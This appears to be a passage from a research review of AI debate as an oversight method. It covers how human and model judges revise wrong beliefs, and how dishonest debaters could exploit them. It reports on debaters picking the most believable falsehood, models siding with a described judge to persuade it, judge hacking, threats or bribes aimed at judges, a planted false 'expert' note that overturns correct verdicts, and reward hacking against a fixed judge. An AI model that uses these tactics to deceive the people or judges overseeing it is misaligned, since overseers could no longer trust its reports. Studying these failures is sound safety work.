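| Strong (70–100) | 33.3% (23 of 69) | 41.9% (31 of 74) | 0.29 | 13.1% (21 of 160) | 26.7% (43 of 161) | < 0.01 |

At every level of confidence, debate led significantly fewer judges to switch from the right answer to the wrong one than consultancy did. The differences in correction were not significant at any level. Debate corrected slightly more wrong judges than consultancy did when their confidence was low or moderate. It corrected fewer when their confidence was strong (bottom row), which is where we should see an advantage if debate were especially good at overturning firm mistakes.

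Two-thirds of the confidently wrong judges were still wrong after a debate. The drop in debate's correction rate from 61.5% to 33.3% is unlikely to be chance. The p-value is about 0.01, though this slightly overstates the evidence because it treats the sessions as independent when each person judged several. Consultancy's smaller drop could easily be chance, but the two drops do not differ significantly.

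The confident judges may still have been reasonable. In the log-odds example used earlier, a judge who weighs evidence perfectly ends up right 71% of the time if they start 55% sure of the wrong answer, but only 30% of the time if they start 85% sure. Some confident judges may have discounted good arguments, but a fair judge with the same starting confidence would also have needed more evidence than most debates supplied.

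Confident judges, who account for just over half the debate sessions, gained almost nothing from debate overall. They made 23 corrections and 21 reversals, so their accuracy rose only from 69.9% to 70.7%. Accuracy rose from 56% to 67% for moderately confident judges and from 57% to 77% for those with low confidence. Different starting points partly explain this gap too, because confident judges were right more often before the debate and so had fewer errors to correct. But if they had started at 56% with the same correction and reversal rates, they would have gained about 7 points, still less than the others.

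They did end with higher accuracy than the confident consultancy judges, whose accuracy fell from 68.5% to 63.4%. The statistical significance of that lead is unclear, because Rahman and colleagues report p < 0.01 for the difference in final accuracy but describe it as approaching significance, and a simple test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.09.

Carro and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their technology debates. They split judges into less and more confident groups at several cut-offs. The less confident judges gained 3.8 to 4.6 points more at every cut-off, but none of these differences was close to significant (all p > 0.15). The direction agrees with the COVID-19 results, but the experiment was too small to confirm them.

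Debate helped judges with low confidence more than judges who were confident and wrong. These results suggest that debate helps more when a judge mostly lacks information than when the judge has to give up a wrong belief.

### Does debate work by supplying what the judge lacks?

Carro and colleagues propose this explanation themselves for why their language-model judges mostly failed to benefit from debate while those of Khan and colleagues benefited. The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment had never seen the story, so the debaters could tell them things they could not otherwise know. If debate works mainly by giving judges such information, it should help a good deal when the judge cannot see a source and much less when the judge can see everything, however tempting the wrong answer is.

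The broadest test, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024), sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini Pro 1.5, a strong model at the time, played the debaters, and four models of equal or lower ability judged. In three of the tasks, the questions were about an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions with images, debaters and judges saw the same material. The researchers also had each judge answer the questions without a debate, which shows what it would have said unaided.

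Debate beat direct answering when the judge could not see the article. When nothing was hidden, the results were mixed, and judges that were weaker than the debaters, but not too weak, gained a little or nothing. Judges who could read the article did at least as well as judges who heard a debate about it. Debate therefore gave judges part of the article's content.

This favours the missing-information explanation, but judges' starting accuracy also differs between the tasks. A judge answering a question about an unseen article usually does poorly at first and so has a lot to gain, while a judge who can see the whole problem often starts higher. Some of the contrast between the tasks would therefore appear even if debate had the same correction and reversal rates in both. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results are also weak because developers train language models to answer questions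 directly and rarely train them to judge debates.

TruthfulQA, one of the tasks without a hidden source, consists of questions chosen to elicit common misconceptions from models. It is the closest thing in the study to a set of counterintuitive questions. If debate helped mainly when the truth is counterintuitive, the gain should be especially large on TruthfulQA. But the study's main results average TruthfulQA with four other text-only tasks, so little or no average gain could hide a benefit on one of them. A common misconception may also not mislead a language model trained on many corrections of it. For most tasks, the researchers also picked the distractor at random from the available wrong answers, so many of their questions probably had no tempting wrong answer.

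Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend. Judges were just as convinced by a lone consultant that chose the wrong answer as by one that chose the right answer. Adding an opponent made judges slightly less accurate when the first debater had chosen correctly and much more accurate when it had chosen incorrectly. The human experiments showed a similar pattern, in which the opponent helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting a false answer.

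### When the judge can see everything

Debate can help even when no source is hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles that the judge could read in full. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. Unlike in ordinary debate, the critic was free to agree. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued alone for its own solution, so no model had to defend an answer it judged to be wrong.

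The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which averages how well they identified correct solutions and how well they identified incorrect ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, depending on the pairing and the judge's instructions, and made no difference in the other two. In those three pairings, the judges' approval rate for incorrect solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct ones as before. Hearing only the proposer had made judges more inclined to agree with it, whether or not it was right.

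The critic did more than tell judges to be sceptical. In one of the successful pairings, the judge (Claude Opus 4.5) was too reluctant to approve solutions when it saw them without any argument, and the most common change to its verdicts was to approve a correct solution. So the corrections seem to have countered whichever mistake the judge tended to make. This somewhat supports the idea that debate helps where a judge's default is wrong, although a general tendency to approve or reject solutions is much cruder than a belief about a particular question.

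Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. It was not enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, because that was true of every model in the study, including those in the pairings where debate failed.

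Judges also had to check what the critic told them. In the successful pairings, judges had worked through the problem themselves in at least 91% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In one of the failed pairings, where both models came from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, that share fell from 82% when the proposer argued alone to 31% when the critic joined in. The judge summarised the disagreement instead of settling it. Both unsuccessful pairings missed both conditions, so the five pairings can't show whether missing only one would make debate fail.

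These results fit the missing-information explanation only if "information" includes facts the judge could have found but didn't. A judge could find an input that makes a program fail without help, but once a critic supplies one, the judge can easily check the program's output. The critic's first statement produced the whole benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal changed almost no verdicts.

In the human experiments, being able to check the information may have mattered as much as receiving it. The correction rate was highest for Khan and colleagues' judges, who had genuine quotations (at least 70%, by the earlier estimate). It was 45% for the COVID-19 judges, who saw only citations, and 35% for the technology judges, who had no sources. This ordering is weak evidence because the experiments differed in many other ways, including how well the researchers trained the judges and how firmly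 people held their first answers.

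## Can language-model judges overcome a wrong prior?

Training debaters takes far more verdicts than people could supply, so the judge will often be a language model. Whether a debate can correct a model's wrong belief seems to depend on where the belief came from. Models correct their own mistakes about as often as people do, but they seldom give up a false belief that a researcher wrote into their instructions.

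### Learned, assigned and induced beliefs

A model's prior is the answer it would give from its training alone. Researchers measure it by asking the model before the debate, as they would a person. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues asked eight models the same kinds of questions about technology as their human judges, before and after a debate. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, again argued both sides.

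The five larger models had few wrong priors to study. They were right 85% to 93% of the time before any debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. Carro and colleagues therefore also assigned beliefs through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The prompt told the judge that it held a general belief, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and told it to answer from that perspective. Half the judges received a true belief and half a false one.

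To check whether a language-model judge had adopted its assigned belief, the researchers counted how often it picked the specific statement that matched that belief. The models followed their assigned beliefs more consistently than people followed their real ones, picking the matching statement 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people.

A third method changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. Carro and colleagues tried this on three small open models, whose internals anyone can edit. They recorded a model's activations while it answered 50 science questions in a role, such as a sceptic with a lifelong fear of flying, and compared them with its activations when it answered as usual. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction v. While the model judged, they adjusted its activations h in eight neighbouring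 layers:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activations lie along the role's direction, and τ is the minimum. If the minimum is 5 and the activations lie at 2, the rule adds 3 units of v. If they already lie at 7, it changes nothing. This keeps the model at least partly in the role without any instruction to adopt it.

### Judges with their own priors

The table shows how debate affected the five larger models when nobody assigned them a belief. The counts are calculated from the reported percentages.

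| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain is statistically significant (p = .044), though Claude Sonnet 4's loss is close to significant (p = .068). Carro and colleagues conclude that weaker models do not reliably benefit from debate the way people do.

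The models' correction rates look better than their accuracies. Together, the five models corrected 42 of 115 wrong answers (37%) and changed 41 of 865 right answers to wrong ones (5%). The 92 people who judged debates on the same topics corrected 35% of their wrong answers and changed 11% of their right ones. The models' overall accuracy barely changed because they started with far more right answers than wrong ones. If they had started at 41% accuracy, as the people did, the same two rates would have raised their accuracy by about 19 points.

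That comparison makes the models look slightly better than they are. Each model judged about 100 questions twice, with the arguments in a different order each time, and the five models probably missed many of the same questions, so the 115 errors are not independent. Some may not be errors, since no outside expert checked the official answers.

Claude Sonnet 4 is the clearest case of a judge that did badly. It did no better with a single consultant than in debate, and its accuracy with the consultant fell from 84.38% to 76.56% (p = .041). In both protocols, most of the answers it abandoned were correct.

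Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not by too much. On this view, Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn from it, while the small open models are too weak to follow its arguments. Carro and colleagues call this explanation tentative because they did not deliberately vary the gap in ability. It also fits GPT-5.2 poorly, since that model is newer and generally stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 and should have gained less from debate if closeness in ability were the problem.

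### Judges told to believe something false

An assigned false belief changed the results a great deal.

| Judge with a false belief | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.54% | 20.20% | 40 of 191 | 7 of 7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.68% | 26.77% | 42 of 163 | 24 of 35 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.06% | 7.58% | 12 of 186 | 9 of 12 |
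| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.13% | 8.08% | 13 of 172 | 23 of 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.67% | 5.56% | 6 of 165 | 28 of 33 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most but was still wrong four times in five after the debate. GPT-5.2 had been second only to Gemini 3 Flash at correcting its own mistakes without losing right answers, but it was the worst at correcting a mistake assigned to it. Without correction for multiple tests, the changes for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 are significant, and those for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash are not.

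The strangest result is in the last column. When judges with a false general belief had first picked the true specific statement, they abandoned it after the debate 81% of the time (91 of 113). Judges with a true general belief dropped a first answer that clashed with that belief 83% of the time (60 of 72). So after a debate, judges nearly always gave the answer that matched their assigned belief, whether the belief was true or false.

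The truth did have some influence. Judges whose first answer matched a false belief gave it up 13% of the time (113 of 877), compared with 1% (12 of 918) for those whose first answer matched a true belief.

The judges may have moved towards the assigned belief because each debater had to argue from one of the two general statements. A judge told that reliable supersonic aircraft do not exist might at first pick the statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights. When the dishonest debater points out the conflict, a judge playing its part properly has to change its answer, which in a human judge we would call a valid inference from a false premise.

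Another result supports this explanation. When Claude Sonnet 4 judges had to answer a second, related question after the debate, accuracy fell from 14.65% to 5.56% among those with a false belief and rose from 88.89% to 96.46% among those with a true one. The debaters had not argued about the second question, so the judges were probably applying the general belief more consistently.

### Is the judge revising a belief or following instructions?

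The final instructions told the judge to set aside its general knowledge and rely only on its earlier belief and the arguments, but allowed it to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues caution that a judge might find these instructions contradictory. Some of the mixed results may therefore reflect how models trade off instructions rather than how they revise beliefs.

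GPT-5.2 presumably still had the knowledge that let it answer 85% of the questions correctly when nobody assigned it a belief. If it answered as a person with a false belief would, it did what the prompt asked. A developer who uses a model as a judge would have no reason to write such a prompt, so the 5.56% is weak evidence of how often GPT-5.2 would reward a falsehood in practice. It does show what could happen if a false assumption got into a judge's instructions by accident, for example through a badly written grading guide.

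Under the same kind of system prompt, consultancy raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief from 11% to 21%, but lowered the accuracy of those with a true belief from 92% to 75%. Consultancies corrected 20% of wrong answers, compared with 8% for debates. Half the consultants argued for the distractor, which a wrong judge already favoured. If nearly all the corrections came from the other half, an honest consultant with no opponent changed a wrong judge's mind about 40% of the time.

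So the instructions did not stop Claude Sonnet 4 from changing its answer. It changed readily when it heard one side, and went back to its assigned belief when an opponent gave it reasons to. The prompts may have contributed, because the final debate prompt repeated the judge's earlier answer and the final consultancy prompt did not. That reminder might make a judge keep a wrong answer, but it can't explain why 23 of 26 right answers changed.

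The judges' confidence also followed the assigned belief. Carro and colleagues analysed the confidence ratings that judges gave after reading the debate, in separate runs where the judges later voted or deliberated as a panel. Judges were about 10 points more confident when their answer matched the assigned belief, but only 3.5 points more confident when it was correct. Keeping only the most confident verdicts improved accuracy for human judges, but for models with a false belief it would select the wrong verdicts.

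### Small models and the order of the arguments

The activation method avoids conflicting instructions, but was not good at creating beliefs. Across the three small models, judges chose the statement that matched the intended belief 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The figure was 76% when the belief was in the system prompt, and 79% when activations were combined with a belief and a demographic persona. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B still picked the true statement about two-thirds of the time when the researchers pushed their activations towards a sceptical role.

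Gemma-3-4B seemed more responsive, with 77% of its answers matching the false belief. However, its accuracy before the debate fell from 72.3% with no intervention to 61.5% when it was pushed towards a well-informed role. The method may simply have damaged its ability to answer.

Debate did not significantly improve accuracy for any small model under any method. With no assigned or induced belief, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 62.8% for Llama, from 68.2% to 58.6% for Qwen and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma. Only Gemma's fall was significant. With a false belief in the system prompt, Llama and Gemma improved by 6 or 7 points, to 32.5% and 17.5%, while Qwen dropped from 44.7% to 13.5%.

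Speaking order had a large effect that these averages don't show. With no assigned belief, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the honest side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. A judge that always sided with whoever came first would score 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. Gemma's gap was about 40 points, so its low accuracy after a debate is weak evidence of how firmly it held its prior. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect.

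### Why did persona judges do better?

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues also gave language-model judges human beliefs, with much more encouraging results. They had GPT-4o take on each human participant's age, politics, education and other details, along with that person's yes-or-no answers to questions about COVID-19. These persona judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, or 77.3% if the debaters did not know the persona. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, and the human judges 70.1%.

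The choice of model can't explain why the two experiments' results differ, because GPT-4o was a judge in both. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, assigned beliefs lowered its accuracy after a debate from 85% to an average of 61%, while in the COVID-19 experiment, personas raised its accuracy by almost 9 points.

The most likely explanation is that the personas seldom gave the judge a wrong answer to the specific question. A skeptical view of the pandemic often had little bearing on a particular claim, as was also true for the people the personas copied. In contrast, each false belief about technology favoured the false statement.

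The averages also suggest that skeptical persona judges did better than GPT-4o with a false belief about technology, which was right only 27% of the time after a debate. The persona judges were right 78.5% of the time on average. If half of them were skeptical, as among the humans, the skeptical ones must have been right at least 57% of the time, even if the mainstream ones were always right. The main results don't give the persona judges' accuracy before the debate or split it by belief, so we can't calculate how many wrong priors debate corrected.

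It is also doubtful that the personas reproduced human judgment. Rahman and colleagues gave the models the same debates that people had judged and counted how often the verdicts agreed. If a persona had given the model a person's biases, agreement should have risen. Instead, GPT-4o's agreement with the person fell slightly, from 67.9% without a persona to 66.1% with one. In consultancies, however, agreement rose from 52.2% to 64.7%.

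The instructions differed too. Carro and colleagues told judges to ignore their general knowledge, while Rahman and colleagues told persona judges in consultancies to find out the truth. They also told these persona judges that evidence counted as verified only if it came with a web address, but did not give this rule to consultancy judges without a persona. If the debate prompts differed in the same way, some of the 9-point advantage could come from stricter attention to evidence rather than from personas.

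The debaters in the COVID-19 experiment could also cite sources, and they were weaker. Qwen2.5-7B, which judged in both experiments, was right 70.7% of the time after GPT-4o debated COVID-19 claims and 58.6% of the time after Claude Opus 4.5 debated technology. The questions were different, so this is only weak evidence that small models struggle more with stronger debaters.

### A false note from an expert

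In ordinary use, a judge may pick up a belief from other text in its prompt, such as an earlier reviewer's comment. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this on agentic judges, language models that can use tools to check their verdicts. Each judge decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as fixing a bug or moving records into a database. The judge could read everything the agent had done, run code, query the database and open files.

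Brown and colleagues first had the judge assess each task three times and took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. Automatic checks determined which verdict was correct. The added sentence therefore gave the wrong verdict whenever the judge had been right, and the right verdict whenever the judge had been wrong.

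The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. It had some effect on all four judges and all five sets of tasks. Across all tasks, it overturned 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts and corrected 30% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a note that always contradicts the judge lowers accuracy if the judge was initially right more than about 62% of the time.

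The higher repair rate might mean that the judge was partly following the evidence, but a judge is also likely to be less sure of its wrong verdicts, and so easier to sway on them. When Brown and colleagues had other models classify the repairs, only about a third came from a better investigation.

A judge can reasonably give some weight to an expert's opinion, since it can't know that the researchers invented the expert. Deferring to the expert is harder to excuse when the judge has already checked the facts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived safely and then failed the agent anyway. In 67% of the correct verdicts that the note overturned for Sonnet 4.6, and 75% for Claude Opus 4.7, the judge investigated much as before, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it. The exact shares are uncertain because a panel of three models, including Opus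 4.7, sorted the cases.

Brown and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Deference to authority may be a better name, because the belief came from somebody else and contradicted the judge's own first verdict. The experiment partly addresses the doubt about assigned beliefs, since nobody instructed these judges to agree with the note. In a further test with Sonnet 4.6, a note asserting a fault had a much larger effect than one telling the judge to check for it. So obedience to instructions is unlikely to be the only reason that models adopt beliefs from their prompts.

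This experiment had no opponent to challenge the note. An honest debater could have pointed to the 200 rows, but that might not have helped, because the judge had already found them.

### Conflicting knowledge and shared mistakes

In a debate, what a model reads often conflicts with what it learned in training. Brown and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that claims in the prompt override what a model has learned, and Sun and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's learned beliefs override text it has retrieved. A debate judge could make both errors. A dishonest debater could persuade it to give up a right answer, as may have happened with the 17 right answers that Claude Sonnet 4 lost. The judge could also ignore a genuine quotation that contradicts a mistake it learned in training.

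The debaters may have learned the same mistakes as the judge. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of questions and the model playing both debaters is wrong on 10%. If their errors are unrelated, the debaters share the judge's mistake on 2% of questions, which is a tenth of the judge's mistakes. If the debaters are wrong only on questions the judge also gets wrong, they share half of the judge's mistakes. On the shared mistakes, the debater assigned the true answer thinks it is false and may not know the fact that would correct the judge. This would fit the finding by Elasky and colleagues that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

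There is only indirect evidence that judges are lenient towards errors they would make themselves. In two of the five sets of tasks that Brown and colleagues used, Sonnet 4.6 was judging its own work, and there the note overturned fewer of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts than of Opus 4.7's. The researchers say this is consistent with a model favouring its own work, but it could equally mean that Sonnet 4.6 found the work easier to check.

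A better test would record the wrong answers a judge gives unaided, then run debates on those questions with two sets of equally capable debaters, one that makes the same mistakes and one that doesn't. If the judge corrected fewer errors with the first set, developers would have a reason to choose judges and debaters with different training.

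## Can a dishonest debater exploit what the judge already believes?

In most experiments so far, researchers picked the wrong answer and told a debater to defend it. A debater that picks its own answer, as in Irving and colleagues' original proposal, could look for the falsehood the judge finds easiest to believe. Tests with assigned answers may therefore understate how often a dishonest debater would win.

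### Three wrong answers to one question

The lighthouse keeper put out his lamp because it was leading ships onto a sandbank. A dishonest debater could claim instead that the keeper wanted to wreck a ship for its cargo, that he was drunk and put the lamp out by mistake, or that he was testing a new lens. The table gives a hypothetical judge's prior for each false claim when it is the only alternative to the truth. The last column assumes the same evidence as in the earlier probability example, with a mean of 1 in favour of the truth and a variance of 2.

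| Wrong answer | Judge's prior for it | Debates it wins |
|---|---|---|
| He wanted to wreck a ship | 70% | 46% |
| He was drunk | 50% | 24% |
| He was testing a lens | 20% | 5% |

If a researcher assigned one of these wrong answers at random, the dishonest side would win 25% of debates on average. A debater free to choose would always defend the wrecking and win 46%. This worst case matters more than the average if training rewards debaters for finding it.

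A dishonest debater has to consider both what the judge expects and what the honest side can quote, so the most believable answer is not always the best one to defend. If the story contradicted the wrecking three times as strongly (a mean of 3 and a variance of 6), a debater who defended that answer would win only 19% of debates and would do better to say the keeper was drunk.

The gap between the average and the worst case grows with the number of wrong answers available. Suppose the judge's log-odds for wrong answers over the truth follow a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge then initially gives a typical wrong answer a 27% probability over the truth, and it wins 8% of debates. The most believable of a hundred wrong answers starts at about 82% and wins 64%. Many questions don't have a hundred distinct wrong answers, but a debater that writes its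 own can also make them more believable by adjusting the wording or mixing in some truth.

Khan et al. and Liu et al. chose fairly tempting wrong answers, but their debaters could not replace a weak one with a more tempting one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* acknowledges that its fixed statements test average-case rather than worst-case robustness. Its debaters also did not know what the judges believed.

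The debaters in these experiments may also have been bad at lying. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when they were supposed to be defending the incorrect answer. Judges who resisted these debaters might still be misled by one that keeps arguing.

Liu and colleagues searched for persuasive text on a small scale. They tested each rhetorically altered debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6-point shift they found in human judges therefore came from text that had already swayed at least one model. Training would repeat this kind of search many more times, and could search over answers as well as wording.

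### Do models choose the judge's side?

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether models pick a side to suit the judge. They began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction.

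The researchers put each question five times to each of four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and treated the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any that at least one model answered inconsistently, leaving 145. They call this a relatively weak way to measure beliefs, but it shows which side a model takes when there is no audience to please.

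Next, they told each model that its goal was to convince a judge, described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief, and asked which side it wanted to defend. One model had put duty above retribution, so they described a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the judge's side. They rarely switched when the prompt did not describe the judge, and the difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they had one.

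The result shows that models told to persuade a judge will choose a position to suit that judge, and debate training gives them the same goal. It doesn't show that they flatter judges without being asked. The questions were also subjective, so a model could argue for harsh punishment in front of a vindictive judge without stating a falsehood. The same model might be less willing to defend a factual claim it believes is false.

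### Does siding with the judge work?

Carro and colleagues then had the models debate each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. They scored persuasiveness with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. A debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability:

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

In debates where both sides wrote their arguments at the same time, o3 had a rating of 110.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 12.9, so o3 should win about 64% of debates between them. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own beliefs than when they argued against them. Consultants also won more often when they argued for what they believed, whether they chose the side or the researchers assigned it.

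Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The result also suggests that a model is less persuasive when it argues for the judge's belief instead of its own. However, the experiment didn't test whether the judge's agreement would make up for that loss. The researchers told the debaters that the judge had a particular outlook, such as being vindictive, but they told Haiku, the judge, to be objective and gave it no such outlook.

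Haiku's own beliefs may also explain the advantage. It usually picked the same side of a question whichever models were debating, with about 85% agreement across repeated judgments. Carro and colleagues infer that its prior beliefs played a substantial role, though they did not measure those beliefs. If Haiku shared most of the debaters' moral views, which is likely for models with similar training, a debater defending its own belief was usually defending Haiku's too, and part of the advantage would come from the judge already agreeing.

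GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model, one for that model's belief and one against it, without knowing which was which. It rated the arguments against the belief as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that models might argue more elaborately against their beliefs, as people sometimes do when they lie. If these arguments still lost more often, Haiku's prior may have outweighed their quality.

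### When both debaters know the judge

A debater that knows what the judge believes might do harm even if it can't choose its answer. Rahman and colleagues found no sign of this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Their persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judges' personas and 77.3% when they did not.

Both debaters had the same information, and the honest one could use it to address a misconception directly. GPT-4o had not been trained to win debates, and the judges were language models whose verdicts only loosely matched those of the people they imitated, so the result is weak evidence about how well a trained debater could exploit a human judge's beliefs. The averages could also hide harm on claims where the persona favoured the wrong verdict, if knowing the persona helped the honest debater on other claims.

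Even when both debaters know what the judge believes, the dishonest one has an advantage because it can choose a wrong answer that the judge will find easier to believe. The honest debater has to defend the true answer and can only choose how to explain it.

### What would a perfect debater do?

In judge hacking, a system learns to win by exploiting the judge's errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, a risk that diverse juries may reduce. They also argue that judges must be robust on all the claims a debater could steer towards, not only typical ones.

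In a recursive protocol, debaters keep breaking a disputed claim into smaller ones until they reach one the judge can decide directly. This makes each decision easier, but it can also give a dishonest debater more chances to find a claim the judge is wrong about. Suppose the judge is wrong about 2% of small claims. If a debater could steer the dispute to any of 50 such claims, and the judge's errors were independent, there would be a 64% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them. Testing the judge on randomly chosen claims would measure only the 2% error rate, so it would understate this risk.

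*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raises a similar worry, that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge. It adds that a debater could bribe or threaten the judge even if it couldn't follow through, as long as the judge believed it could.

A forum post, *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, argues that perfect debaters might not answer the question. In its example, the debaters are asked for 2 + 2, and one says 4. The other describes a way to greatly reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and argues that rewarding this answer will train the system to provide more such information. A judge who cares about the consequences may declare the second debater the winner. The post states over 99% confidence that this is a problem for perfect play with such judges, but much less confidence about what it means in practice.

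The post is mostly about useful answers rather than plausible falsehoods. But if an answer doesn't have to address the question, a dishonest debater has far more falsehoods to choose from. The post's example is a seemingly wonderful solution to a major problem, which many judges would like to believe.

In the comments, a reader objects that the judge could use the valuable information and still mark 4 as the correct answer. If rewarding the other answer would be harmful, a rational judge would see this and refuse. The author replies that all humans have inconsistencies and that perfect play will exploit them. The argument then depends on judges' errors. The reply is also about perfect debaters, and the author says it is much less clear when such problems would appear with weaker ones.

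The post also concludes that limiting debaters to yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers would remove the problem in practice. The restriction would also stop a debater from searching for a more believable falsehood. Most of the experiments described so far had this restriction, so they could not have detected either problem. But a system limited this way would be less useful, and could be unsafe if the right response is to point out a mistake in the question. And if an AI system writes the options, it can choose a tempting falsehood as one of them.

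### Can an honest opponent point out the false intuition?

The honest debater's obvious defence is to name the judge's false intuition and explain why it is wrong. In the lighthouse debate, the honest side could say, "You assume that a keeper who puts out his lamp means harm, but this lamp was leading ships onto a sandbank." Irving and Askell hope that a biased judge will adjust once someone reveals the bias, and that depends on replies like this one.

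Sometimes the judge can check the honest debater's reply by thinking it through, without needing a source or having to trust the debater. For example, a judge may believe that a price ends up where it started if it rises by 50% and then falls by 50%. The honest debater can suggest trying it with a price of 100, which rises to 150 and then falls to 75.

The lighthouse reply is different, because the judge can't work out where the sandbank is. The dishonest debater can also make a matching speech, saying that the judge wants the keeper to be a hero. If each side always claims that intuitions favouring its opponent are misleading, the claim carries no information. If the judge's intuitions are right on 80% of questions, a judge who gave way whenever a debater challenged an intuition would be right only 20% of the time.

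If a judge starts out 80% confident in a wrong answer, the honest debater needs evidence more than four times as likely to appear when the judge's intuition is wrong as when it is right. Suppose debaters can find a convincing, genuine quotation 60% of the time when they challenge a false intuition, but something equally convincing only 10% of the time when they challenge a sound one. Such a quotation multiplies the odds of the counterintuitive answer by six, which raises its probability from 20% to 60%. Without a way to check that quotations are genuine, dishonest debaters could invent them and the honest side would lose this advantage.

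The evidence also has to address the belief that is misleading the judge. In the original lighthouse debate, the judge was wrong about why the keeper burned the letter, so a line in which the keeper worries that the pilot will lose his job would have helped more than further proof about the sandbank. Even then, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one, as Liu and colleagues point out.

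The honest debater must also get a chance to reply. In some debates in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, the second debater saw the first one's argument in each round before answering, and so had the last word. Haiku significantly favoured the second debater in five of the six pairings of models. A dishonest debater who speaks last could save its appeal to a false intuition for the final speech.

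### What happens when debaters train against a judge?

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested how training affects a judge's reliability. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a model on rewards from another model. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The solver wrote its own answer, so it could learn which wrong solutions the judge would accept.

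In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the solution. The solver's rewards kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers averaged eight verdicts on each solution, which reduces random errors but not errors that the judge makes every time.

In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's reliability stayed stable for much longer, and the solver kept most of its accuracy as training continued. Peak accuracy was about 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the small gain at the peak, because on a task without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

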